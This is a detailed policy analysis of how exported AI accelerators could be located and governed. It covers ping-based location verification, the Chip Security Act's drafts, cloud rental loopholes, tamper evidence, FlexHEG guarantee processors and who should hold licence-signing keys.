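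Much of the 10 milliseconds may come from things other than distance. Suppose the chip is 300 kilometres away, which accounts for 3 milliseconds. A roundabout cable route adds 2 milliseconds, routers add 1, and the chip takes 4 to produce the signature. The server still places the chip within 1,000 kilometres, which is correct but imprecise. Ordinary delay can only add time, so it can enlarge the circle but can't put the chip outside it. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald likewise writes that officials can rule out that the chip is farther away than it should be.

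The server can repeat the measurement and keep the fastest answer. If three attempts take 14, 10 and 19 milliseconds, it uses the 10-millisecond result. Several servers narrow the area further, because the chip has to be inside all of their circles.

Suppose a company says that a GPU is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so if the GPU answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in Hainan, even if the signal travels by radio. An answer that takes 25 milliseconds could have come over fibre from up to 2,500 kilometres away, which includes Hainan, but the GPU may just as well be in Singapore with a slow connection. A slow answer therefore doesn't prove the company's claim, but it doesn't prove smuggling either. Close to a border, the answer has to be much faster. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so even a 2-millisecond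 answer to a server there, which allows 200 kilometres over fibre, would not rule China out.

Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal covers that distance and back over fibre in only a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is easily enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not two data centres in the same city, and it might not distinguish Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait.

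A full attestation report takes far too long to serve as a ping. Schambach and colleagues' system needed 1.2 seconds, in which a signal could travel 120,000 kilometres and back. The chip needs a faster way to sign a short reply. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, this should require only a firmware update from NVIDIA, since the chips already have the hardware for communication. Grunewald told Transformer that a demonstration on H100s had worked.

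The measurement locates the device key, not the GPU itself. If an owner forwards the nonce to a genuine GPU abroad, the answer arrives later and the circle of possible locations grows, so a relay cannot make a distant GPU look close. But if somebody extracts the key from the GPU, a quick and valid answer no longer shows where the GPU is. Better timing does not help, because it only measures the distance to whichever device answers with the key. The location check is therefore only as reliable as the chip's resistance to tampering by its owner. Voltgrid News repeats a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted.

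### CSET's comparison of methods

In 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared five categories of methods for locating exported chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation covers satellite positioning (GPS), pings, and "topology-based" methods, which estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to. Feldgoise explained their results in an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026).

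To qualify, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

GPS has a weakness similar to that of Windows XP's hardware hash, because the device works out its own position and its report passes through equipment that the owner controls. Shao (2026), in the law journal note *Chip Wall*, calls one class of methods "asset-reported", a term that fits GPS well. With pings, the server makes the measurement itself.

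Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that qualified, physical inspections and pings, modelling the cost of each and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is because an inspector who could check 1,000 chips a day would need 100 days to check 100,000 chips once, whereas a few servers could ping them all every day.

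Because the result holds in every scenario, it does not depend on a single guess about costs, but the scenarios all use the same model and are not field evidence. The comparison is also about value for money. An inspector who opens a server can learn things that a ping cannot show, such as that the machine is a dummy. CSET recommends physical inspection as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results. It wants the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, to initially accept any method that meets the four criteria.

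Feldgoise says that pings have serious limitations. They are accurate only to within 20 miles, and Voltgrid News reports that they cannot show who is using a chip. Feldgoise expects location checks in general to give investigators leads and to make smugglers spend money on evading them. The extra cost would deter some smuggling, but Feldgoise considers it impossible to know how much.

### How many chips go missing

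The case for location checks depends partly on how many chips are smuggled. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. That would be about 2% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count, although the two figures may not cover the same chip models.

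The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates from detected smuggling. Indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten schemes, which together give a minimum. The true total is twice that minimum if half of all smuggling remains hidden and ten times the minimum if 90% does, and Feldgoise does not know which is closer to the truth.

Epoch AI handles this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a plausible value for each unknown quantity, calculates a total, and repeats this many times to get a range. Epoch AI makes one estimate from evidence of chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and another from evidence of chips on sale in China. Smugglers have to both divert a chip and resell it, so the two totals should roughly agree. Agreement would be reassuring, but less so than if the two sets of evidence were independent, because some sources describe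 both the diversion and the resale of the same chips.

A location check could help in cases like that of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that Epoch AI uses as an example. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from NVIDIA. C4ADS (2026) cites press reports that put the company's imports of NVIDIA hardware at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. The gap could be innocent if, for example, the chips are in storage or at another site. If each chip had to respond to a nearby server, the company could quickly show that they were in Malaysia, and officials would know which ones to look for if any were not there.

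### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, now close to passage in the US Congress, would make some check of this kind compulsory. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025. The official version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists seven other sponsors, including Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. In the draft from Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act* (2025), the sponsors argue that better detection would let the government relax export controls elsewhere and approve larger shipments to partner countries. O'Gara and colleagues made much the same argument for on-chip mechanisms in general.

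The bill requires exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. A redraft on the House Rules Committee website added periodic on-site audits to the definition. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 to approve a revised version, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026) quotes that version at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and finds that the committee lengthened most of the deadlines.

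| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires suitable stronger mechanisms | It must | It may, within two years of the assessment |

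The reporting duty also changed. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the earlier bill required exporters to notify BIS if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in an unauthorised place or that somebody had tampered with the mechanism. A GPU that stopped responding might never have led to a report, because silence is weak evidence of where a GPU is. The March version requires a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that nobody has diverted the chip. This suits pings much better, because they can confirm that a chip is close but can never prove that it is far away.

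A later version, dated 28 June 2026 and published by the House Rules Committee (2026), weakened the reporting requirement again. It says the Commerce Department's rule "may include" the requirement, whereas the March text said the rule "includes" it. Commerce could therefore decide that silent chips need no report.

In July, members of Congress moved to add the Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the package on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the measures needed before joining the bill, according to Faisal (2026,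 *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of 4 December, Congress had not released the bill's final text.

### Detection or disablement

The public versions require detection only. In the March text, the mechanism has to enable "reliable verification" of whether somebody has diverted a chip, and a chip that fails the check can keep working. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, goes further. In CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the group says that the law explicitly forbids kill switches, and quotes a clause about mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (A geofenced chip would work only in permitted places.)

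The quoted clause only stops anyone from construing the Act as requiring such mechanisms. Manufacturers could still add them, and the clause would not affect what the government could demand under other laws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the bill, wrote that the planned assessment of stronger mechanisms would cover ones that slow a chip down or switch it off. If the clause stays in the final defence bill, it should prevent Commerce from using the Act to require a kill switch after that assessment.

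Disabling a chip would be a separate decision from verifying its location. A ping produces a time and a signature, and what happens next depends on the law and on whether the chip can disable itself. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for these checks from a research institute, mentions that regulators might one day lock or throttle chips in restricted places, but only once other on-chip mechanisms exist.

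### What the industry says it can do

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA seems to have been more optimistic in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review that company representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

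Foster sponsors the bill and has an interest in making it look feasible, so this account alone would be weak evidence. But it is consistent with the H100 demonstration and with AI Frontiers' view that the chips already have the necessary hardware. It is fairer to call the approach untested than infeasible, since a demonstration on a few chips provides little evidence about false alarms across hundreds of thousands.

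How hard the mandate is to meet also depends on which mechanism Commerce chooses. The options include inspections, company attestations, pings and, according to Faisal, possibly inventory monitoring. Signing a statement about its chips poses no technical obstacle for a company, but signed statements and inventories are the kind of evidence that failed CSET's security test. Commerce could therefore satisfy the Act with a method that CSET considers inadequate.

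NVIDIA's public position has moved towards the sponsors'. The CAIS Action Fund quotes NVIDIA's earlier slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." On 30 November, NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States and said it would keep checking at customers' sites that its products were still where they were permitted to be. Fleet Intelligence is closer to an inventory tool than to a ping, because the customer supplies the site labels. According to Voltgrid News, NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that declines.

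Rehman objects that the "periodic" audits in the March text need not be surprise visits, and a company with notice can prepare. The replicas in the Super Micro case are a good reason to take this objection seriously. Commerce could address it without a change to the Act by reserving the right, in its rules, to arrive unannounced.

### Renting a chip that never moves

Customers can use accelerators remotely, so a chip may pass every location check while someone in China is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* made this objection soon after the sponsors introduced the bill. A GPU in Singapore would return the same ping whether it ran ordinary cloud services for an American company or belonged to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

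The objection has become stronger since then. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) called remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for buyers who cannot import chips. Better location checks could lead more of these buyers to rent computing power through the cloud, by making smuggling riskier without adding risk to renting.

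The Commerce Department addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. The points combine a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the limit is around 760 H100s. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. NVIDIA says it is applying the rule worldwide and wants Congress to give the rule a firmer legal basis. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two measures bound for the defence bill, also covers remote access.

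The evidence for a limit like this comes from the cloud company's customer records, because the GPU holds no information about where the customer has its headquarters. According to the same article by Faisal, The Information reported that NVIDIA now demands lists of customers and their needs before it allocates chips to neoclouds. NVIDIA declined to comment. Such lists would help find obvious cases, but they have the same weakness as the old export paperwork, because a shell company in a third country can rent GPUs as easily as it can buy them. A regulator would also have to combine several providers' records to notice a customer that stayed just below the limit at each.

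### Chips that do not answer

A chip's failure to respond is as ambiguous in a location check as in attestation, but a regulator with a register of the chips that should respond can still use that failure as a lead.

Suppose the register contains a million exported chips. Smugglers have diverted 5,000 of them and taken them offline, and 2% of the remaining 995,000 are silent for ordinary reasons. The regulator sees 24,900 silent chips, about one in five of which has been diverted. Only one in 200 chips in the whole register has been diverted, so an inspector who follows up silent chips should find diverted ones 40 times as often as an inspector who picks chips at random. About four out of five visits to follow up silent chips would still be to honest owners. AI Frontiers argues more generally that even an imperfect check can give BIS an early signal and direct its investigators.

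The March text allows but does not require Commerce to keep such a record, with the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman would make the record compulsory, partly because treaty inspectors could use it later. This seems the most valuable change on Rehman's list, because pings, audits and returns of broken chips all depend on knowing which chips should exist.

The Act would apply to a chip only when somebody exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Under the March text, Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement, so if the bill becomes law this month, chips exported before December 2027 might have no location-verification mechanism unless somebody later resells them lawfully. Smugglers have reportedly taken hundreds of thousands of chips to China, and the people holding them will certainly not report where they are. Location checks can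 reduce further diversion, but they cannot recover these chips. They also do not cover accelerators from manufacturers outside US jurisdiction, which a treaty would have to include.

### Training and inference

A treaty that limits large training runs raises the hardest of the four questions, because the same accelerators perform training and inference with the same kinds of arithmetic. Outside observers cannot tell from a chip's identity or location which of the two it is running, so they have to look for differences in how many chips work together.

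O'Gara and colleagues treat heavy traffic between chips as a sign of both training and inference. In the simplest kind of training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, works on its own share of the data, and then exchanges corrections with the other groups. For a model with 100 billion weights and two bytes per correction, each copy produces 200 gigabytes of corrections at every step. A 500-token answer to a customer takes up only a few kilobytes, but inference can also create heavy traffic inside a data centre, because developers spread large models over many chips that exchange data for every token. Heavy internal traffic with little data going in or out may therefore suggest training, but it doesn't rule out inference.

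Power use also hints at whether a site is running training or inference. Chips training the same model tend to compute and wait at the same time, so the site's power use rises and falls with them, whereas power use for inference follows the customers' working day. But operators smooth out the swings from training for ordinary engineering reasons, and an inference provider with customers on every continent may have no quiet hours.

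Newer training methods make the distinction between training and inference less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program grades them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Writing the answers is inference and can take up most of the computation. From outside, such a training run may look like heavy chatbot use even though it serves no customers, so provider records would be a useful addition to power and network readings.

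The most direct evidence would be workload attestation, a signed statement of which program the accelerator's server is running. The program hashes in Schambach and colleagues' ENCLAVEX could show that a machine is running an inference-only program, as long as the approved version cannot do anything else.

To check a training run in more detail, a verifier could have the developer save the weights at intervals and then use trusted hardware to rerun a random sample of the segments between saves. Rerunning 1% of a run of 10^25 operations would take 1,000 accelerators about three days at the speed in the earlier licensing example. That is a modest amount of computing, but the verifier would need the weights and the training data, which are what the developer most wants to protect. The check also would not reveal runs the developer never declared.

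| Evidence | What it could show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider records | Who rents the chips, and how many | In use for the Commerce rule |
| Power readings | Whether a site is busy, and sometimes the pattern of work | Operators collect them; Koopmanschap and Barten suggest them for treaties |
| Network monitoring | How many chips work on one job | Proposed; cannot reliably separate training from inference |
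| Workload attestation | Which approved program is running | Research systems such as ENCLAVEX |
| On-chip metering | How much a chip has computed | No working prototypes in the survey that Ansari cites |

US law is unlikely to speed this up soon. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expected the Act's assessment of stronger mechanisms to cover workload checks. Under the March deadlines, Commerce could take two years to complete the assessment and two more to require any resulting mechanisms, so a mandate might not arrive until the end of 2030. Provider records and power readings are available now, and a regulator could start by comparing them. If a site reports 200 rented GPUs but draws enough electricity for 2,000, the regulator should inspect it, whatever its GPUs are computing.

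## Which adversaries a binding can withstand, and who controls it

How well a binding holds depends on who wants to break it. Comparing records with electricity use can expose an owner who lies about a site, but it provides little evidence about an owner who is prepared to open the chips. Microsoft chose a fairly weak adversary. In its 2001 bulletin, it predicted success at "deterring the casual copier" and made no claim about determined experts.

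By that standard, Windows XP activation probably worked. Someone who borrowed a disc had to get past Microsoft's server or a telephone agent, and could buy a copy instead. Most pirated installations used one of two leaked volume keys, which suggests that copiers found it easier to avoid the binding than to break it. This evidence is indirect. It also shows how deterrence weakens, since a casual copier needed no skill to use a key once somebody had published it.

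A buyer under export controls who obtains a diverted accelerator can't give up on breaking the binding and pay the normal price instead, and may have the hardware in a private building for years. The defender does gain one advantage, because an attacker who has to open a chip must usually repeat the work on the next one, whereas a program that defeats a software check can be copied for free.

### Three tiers of adversary

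Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property and divides adversaries into three tiers. The table matches these tiers to the weaknesses of hardware binding.

| Adversary | Realistic attacks | Weaknesses that suit them | Aim of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting | Mostly on software and firmware | Altered licence checks, false serial numbers, misused exemptions | Make cheating cost more than complying |
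| Well-funded non-state groups in permissive countries | Physical attacks on selected chips | Relays, reused licences, extracted device keys | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| States with semiconductor laboratories | Altering individual chips, or interfering with design and manufacture | Stolen signing keys, false certificates, hidden flaws in a whole production run | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

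Signed firmware and secure boot, which high-end accelerators already have, can stop most attacks by ordinary companies. Physical attacks are harder to stop. A chip's power use can reveal something about the key it is using, and a disturbance in its power supply can make a check give the wrong result. Designers can add circuits that hide the leak and detect the disturbance, but these take up space on the chip. Ansari doubts that the 40,000 transistors Petrie allows for each security block would be enough to include them.

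A state laboratory could probably alter any single chip, but Ansari considers altering thousands economically implausible. A state poses a more serious danger if it inserts a flaw during design or in the factory, because every chip in the production run would then have it.

The tiers are a useful guide, but less capable adversaries can become able to carry out attacks from a higher tier. The researchers who extracted processor attestation keys in 2025 spent less than $1,000 on equipment, so a small company could afford that attack.

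The number of chips an attacker needs to compromise also depends on the goal. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that evading a limit on training requires compromising many chips, while breaking rules on how people may use a finished model requires only a few. Stealing the weights may take just one, so hardware secure enough for a treaty on training could be far too weak to protect weights from the same state.

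### Tamper resistance and tamper evidence

Tamper-resistant hardware is difficult to open or alter. Tamper-evident hardware may be easier to open, but shows afterwards that somebody has done so. Tamper-responsive hardware erases its keys or disables itself during the attempt.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how a responsive enclosure could work. A fine conducting mesh surrounds the chip, and cutting it changes its electrical resistance. Sensors detect the change and trigger the response, and a battery keeps them running if somebody unplugs the machine. IBM and Private Machines sell four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Those devices protect small processors, whereas an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and any path for air or coolant is a possible way in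 for an attacker. A false alarm could also destroy a working accelerator.

Tamper evidence is simpler. It can rely on seals and continuous video, and it probably doesn't need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism. Data centres usually have cameras already.

Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard against states. Petrie and Aarne accept that states can probably compromise the best enclosures available today, so a treaty that demanded perfect tamper resistance would have no hardware to use. But a state that wanted to exceed a training limit would have to tamper with many chips, and inspectors would need to find only one tampered chip.

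Suppose inspectors examine a random 1% of the chips at a site and always recognise tampering. If the owner has altered 1,000 chips, the chance that the inspectors miss them all is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. With 100 altered chips it is 37%, and with one it is 99%. If the inspectors recognise only one in ten of the altered chips they examine, the owner with 1,000 has a 37% chance of escaping detection. Missed tampering is a real concern because people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, according to Petrie and Aarne.

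This approach is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks states' accounts of their nuclear material through inspections and remote surveillance. The agency can't switch off a reactor itself, but other states may act on its findings. Chips are harder to track than nuclear material, which gives off radiation that border guards can detect.

Inspectors also have to find the tampering soon enough for other states to respond. Aarne and Petrie put numbers on this with a simple model of two rival states. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each state and winning an AI race is worth 1.5, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, then:

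value of cheating first = 1.5 × 0.9 × the cheat's chance of winning

This is less than 1, the value of cooperating, as long as the cheat's chance of winning is below 74%. Frequent inspections help by keeping the cheat's head start short. But if winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit falls to 56%, so the model gives much less reason to expect cooperation from a state that badly wants to win.

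### Where inspectors cannot go

Tamper evidence is useless if nobody inspects it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) limits its use to cases where inspectors can reach the chips and nobody needs to stop misuse immediately. Smuggled accelerators fail the first condition because the new owner won't let American officials inspect them. That owner has also already accepted the risk of punishment.

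Treaty members could agree to treat a refused inspection as a violation. But a government might admit inspectors everywhere they ask to go and claim that some of its chips were lost in transit, which Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem". They suggest denying operating licences to the missing chips. A government that is telling the truth would lose nothing, because it no longer has those chips.

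That answer requires hardware that stops working without a licence and resists tampering by its owner, possibly for years in a state laboratory. Tamper evidence therefore suits treaties whose members admit inspectors, but does little for export controls once a chip has disappeared. For missing chips, a realistic aim is to make unlocking each one slow and expensive. If unlocking a chip costs more than the chip is worth, a smuggler has little reason to buy it, though a state that wants the chip's secrets may still pay to unlock it.

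### What FlexHEG would check

FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee") is an attempt to design hardware that rival states could all trust. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, originated the concept, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, commissioned a three-part study of it. The two 2025 reports by Aarne and Petrie are part of this study, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is its overview. These writers are developing the idea themselves, so their confidence that some version is feasible deserves some caution.

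The central part of the design is the enclosed guarantee processor, which Ansari compares with Petrie's security blocks. All the AI chip's data passes through this processor, so it can record the data, encrypt it and sign statements about it.

To measure a training run, each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to its chip's results, recording how much computation went into them. Suppose chip A performs 3 units of work and sends the result to chips B and C, which each add 2 units before chip D combines their results. Adding the totals from B and C gives 5 + 5 = 10, which counts A's work twice. The receipts have to identify the shared step so that D can record the correct total, 3 + 2 + 2 = 7.

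The developer can then prove that training a model took fewer than 10^25 operations without revealing the exact number or the training method. A guarantee processor could also respond to location checks, confirm that a model had undergone a particular test, or encrypt weights so that only other approved devices could decrypt them. Like a meter or an attestation, it could not show what a user intends.

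All this checking takes computing power. In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues estimated that an H100 without dedicated encryption circuits would use about 3% of its computing power to encrypt all the traffic on its fast links to other GPUs.

### How an open design might earn trust

A state has little reason to trust a sealed device that its rival designed. The US National Security Agency has faced suspicion of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, and Aarne and Petrie cite this as a reason why publishing a design may not be enough. They suggest that experts from each side review every design choice and ask for a justification, because a hidden weakness that reviewers might overlook would be harder for its designers to justify in detail.

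The factory could still build something else. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors watch production and send a random sample, perhaps one device in 1,000, for detailed imaging and tests. If someone had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. Distributing devices to customers at random would also prevent a buyer from collecting a batch that an accomplice had altered.

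If two blocs still did not trust each other, each could make its own guarantee processor, and the device would stop if the two processors gave different outputs. Exploiting a hidden flaw in one would then achieve little unless the other had it too. However, either bloc could stop the device by making its own processor malfunction.

Software is easier to check than a physical enclosure. In *flexHEG*, Davidad points to a US military research project that used mathematical proof to produce software without exploitable bugs. Nobody can prove an enclosure secure in the same way. Makers of secure enclosures also tend to keep their methods secret, which makes attacks harder but conflicts with the openness that FlexHEG depends on.

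### How soon such hardware could exist

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described work on a demonstration unit that was made from ordinary components for less than $5,000 and was not meant to meet the full security requirements. By April 2026, according to Ansari, nobody had manufactured the FlexHEG design or tested it against physical attacks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, also from April 2026, still lists tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators among proposed solutions. A start-up called TamperSec is working on such enclosures, according to a recruitment notice by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong, but the notice is not evidence that they withstand attack.

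Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. New chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones from the most advanced AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a manufacturer that started this month would finish between the summer of 2030 and late 2034. Earlier estimates from CNAS and Ansari add up to a similar range, 5.5 to 8 years.

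*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting AI systems from state attackers, says that designers must include security features in an accelerator before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory.

Ansari compares these timelines with the period in which a few companies in allied countries make nearly all advanced chips, because governments need that concentration to impose a common design. That period might end around 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. These dates are rough, but even the optimistic one leaves little room for delay.

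Equipment added to existing machines would be quicker to deploy. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card, which already handles traffic between servers. Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* likewise proposes a system that rival states could fit to existing hardware. An added part is easier to separate from the chip it monitors, so it would rely more on seals and inspectors. FlexHEG's designers wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, and only an added part now seems able to come close to that date.

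### Kill switches and back doors

The dispute over control is mainly about whether anyone should be able to stop a chip that someone else owns. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster wanted rules to prevent chips from starting up unless they were licensed under export controls. The Chip Security Act, which Foster later co-sponsored, requires only detection.

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls a built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Its main historical example is the Clipper Chip, an NSA encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and users had little reason to trust a product with built-in government access. NVIDIA does support software for monitoring and repairs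 if customers know about it and consent.

China's government has raised the same worry from the buyer's side. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced that it had summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The notice cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was ready, but it included no technical evidence of a back door. The episode shows that an American proposal can damage foreign trust before any chip contains the proposed feature.

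NVIDIA's argument is strong against secret access and remote shutdown, but weaker against a signed answer to a location check, because that answer gives nobody access to the owner's data and can't stop the chip. NVIDIA's products already depend on a central secret, the key that signs their firmware, and anyone who stole it could do great harm even if no law required a kill switch.

Supporters of on-chip verification reply that it doesn't need to include a way to disable chips. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes enforcement as an optional addition, and Petrie and colleagues say that a FlexHEG used only for verification would give states no new coercive power. The owner would know what each statement revealed and could refuse to provide it.

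This reply depends on the wiring as well as the policy. If a guarantee processor can block the chip's data, a later firmware update could turn a verification device into an enforcement device. A design in which the processor can observe the chip but cannot stop it would protect the buyer better. The FlexHEG design would also keep the self-destruct circuit separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Even then, a government could punish an owner for refusing to answer, but it would have to do so openly, through law or diplomacy.

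### Who should hold the signing key

If chips need licences, who holds the signing key affects how likely abuse is, how serious an outage would be and how willing foreign customers are to buy.

| Who signs licences | Abuse | Outages | Foreign demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | It could cut off customers, or its government could order it to | One company's failure can stop every chip | Buyers must trust the company and its government |
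| One government | It could cut off rivals or critics | A political dispute or administrative failure can stop renewals | Likely to be lowest in countries that fear a cut-off |
| Several parties, all of whom must sign | Any one of them can stop the chips | One absence or refusal is enough | Acceptable mainly to states that trust every signer |
| Several parties, any of whom may sign | Stopping a chip takes a refusal by all of them | Chips keep working while one signer remains | Probably highest, since a buyer needs only one willing signer |

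A manufacturer has a commercial reason not to cut off its customers, but this protects them only as long as its government does not intervene. Ansari expects importing states to resist any scheme that lets a few chip-producing countries disable the importers' hardware. A game-theoretic study that Ansari cites found that very strict export controls can backfire by speeding up the growth of a rival's chip industry. If buyers switched to other suppliers as a result, the binding would cover fewer of the world's chips.

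Sharing the key reduces some risks and increases others. Suppose there are five signers, each unavailable 5% of the time, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing its key to a thief. If all five must sign, a licence is available only 77% of the time, but a thief has a 1 in 10 billion chance of collecting every key in a year. If any one signature is enough, licences are almost always available, but the yearly chance that a thief can issue them is about 5%. Requiring three of the five gives 99.9% availability and a yearly theft risk of about 1 in 100,000.

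These figures assume that the signers fail independently, which is unlikely in politics. Three allies could use a three-of-five rule to cut off the other two. But letting any one signer issue licenses could weaken export controls, because a single sympathetic government could license every smuggled chip.

Aarne and Petrie partly avoid this by using different thresholds for different decisions. New rules would need signatures from all the main states, so no group could impose restrictions on the others. Existing rules would expire after perhaps three months unless a majority extended them, so one state could not shut down everyone's chips by refusing to agree. The idea of firmware that several parties renew together dates back at least to *flex HEGs memo* (2024).

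Extensions create a loophole because states could agree on stricter rules and then secretly sign an extension of the old ones for their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and blocks any that conflict, though they leave the details to future research. They would also like chips to fall back on basic permissions if all the signatures lapsed, so that small groups of chips could keep working, but early versions would probably lack this because it is difficult to build.

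A scheme that only verifies still depends on whoever certifies the device keys. But if that certifier fails or disappears, inspectors lose information while hospitals and laboratories can still use their computers. Designers should therefore use separate keys for certification and operating licences. Governments should decide who will sign the licences before any manufacturer builds chips that need them.
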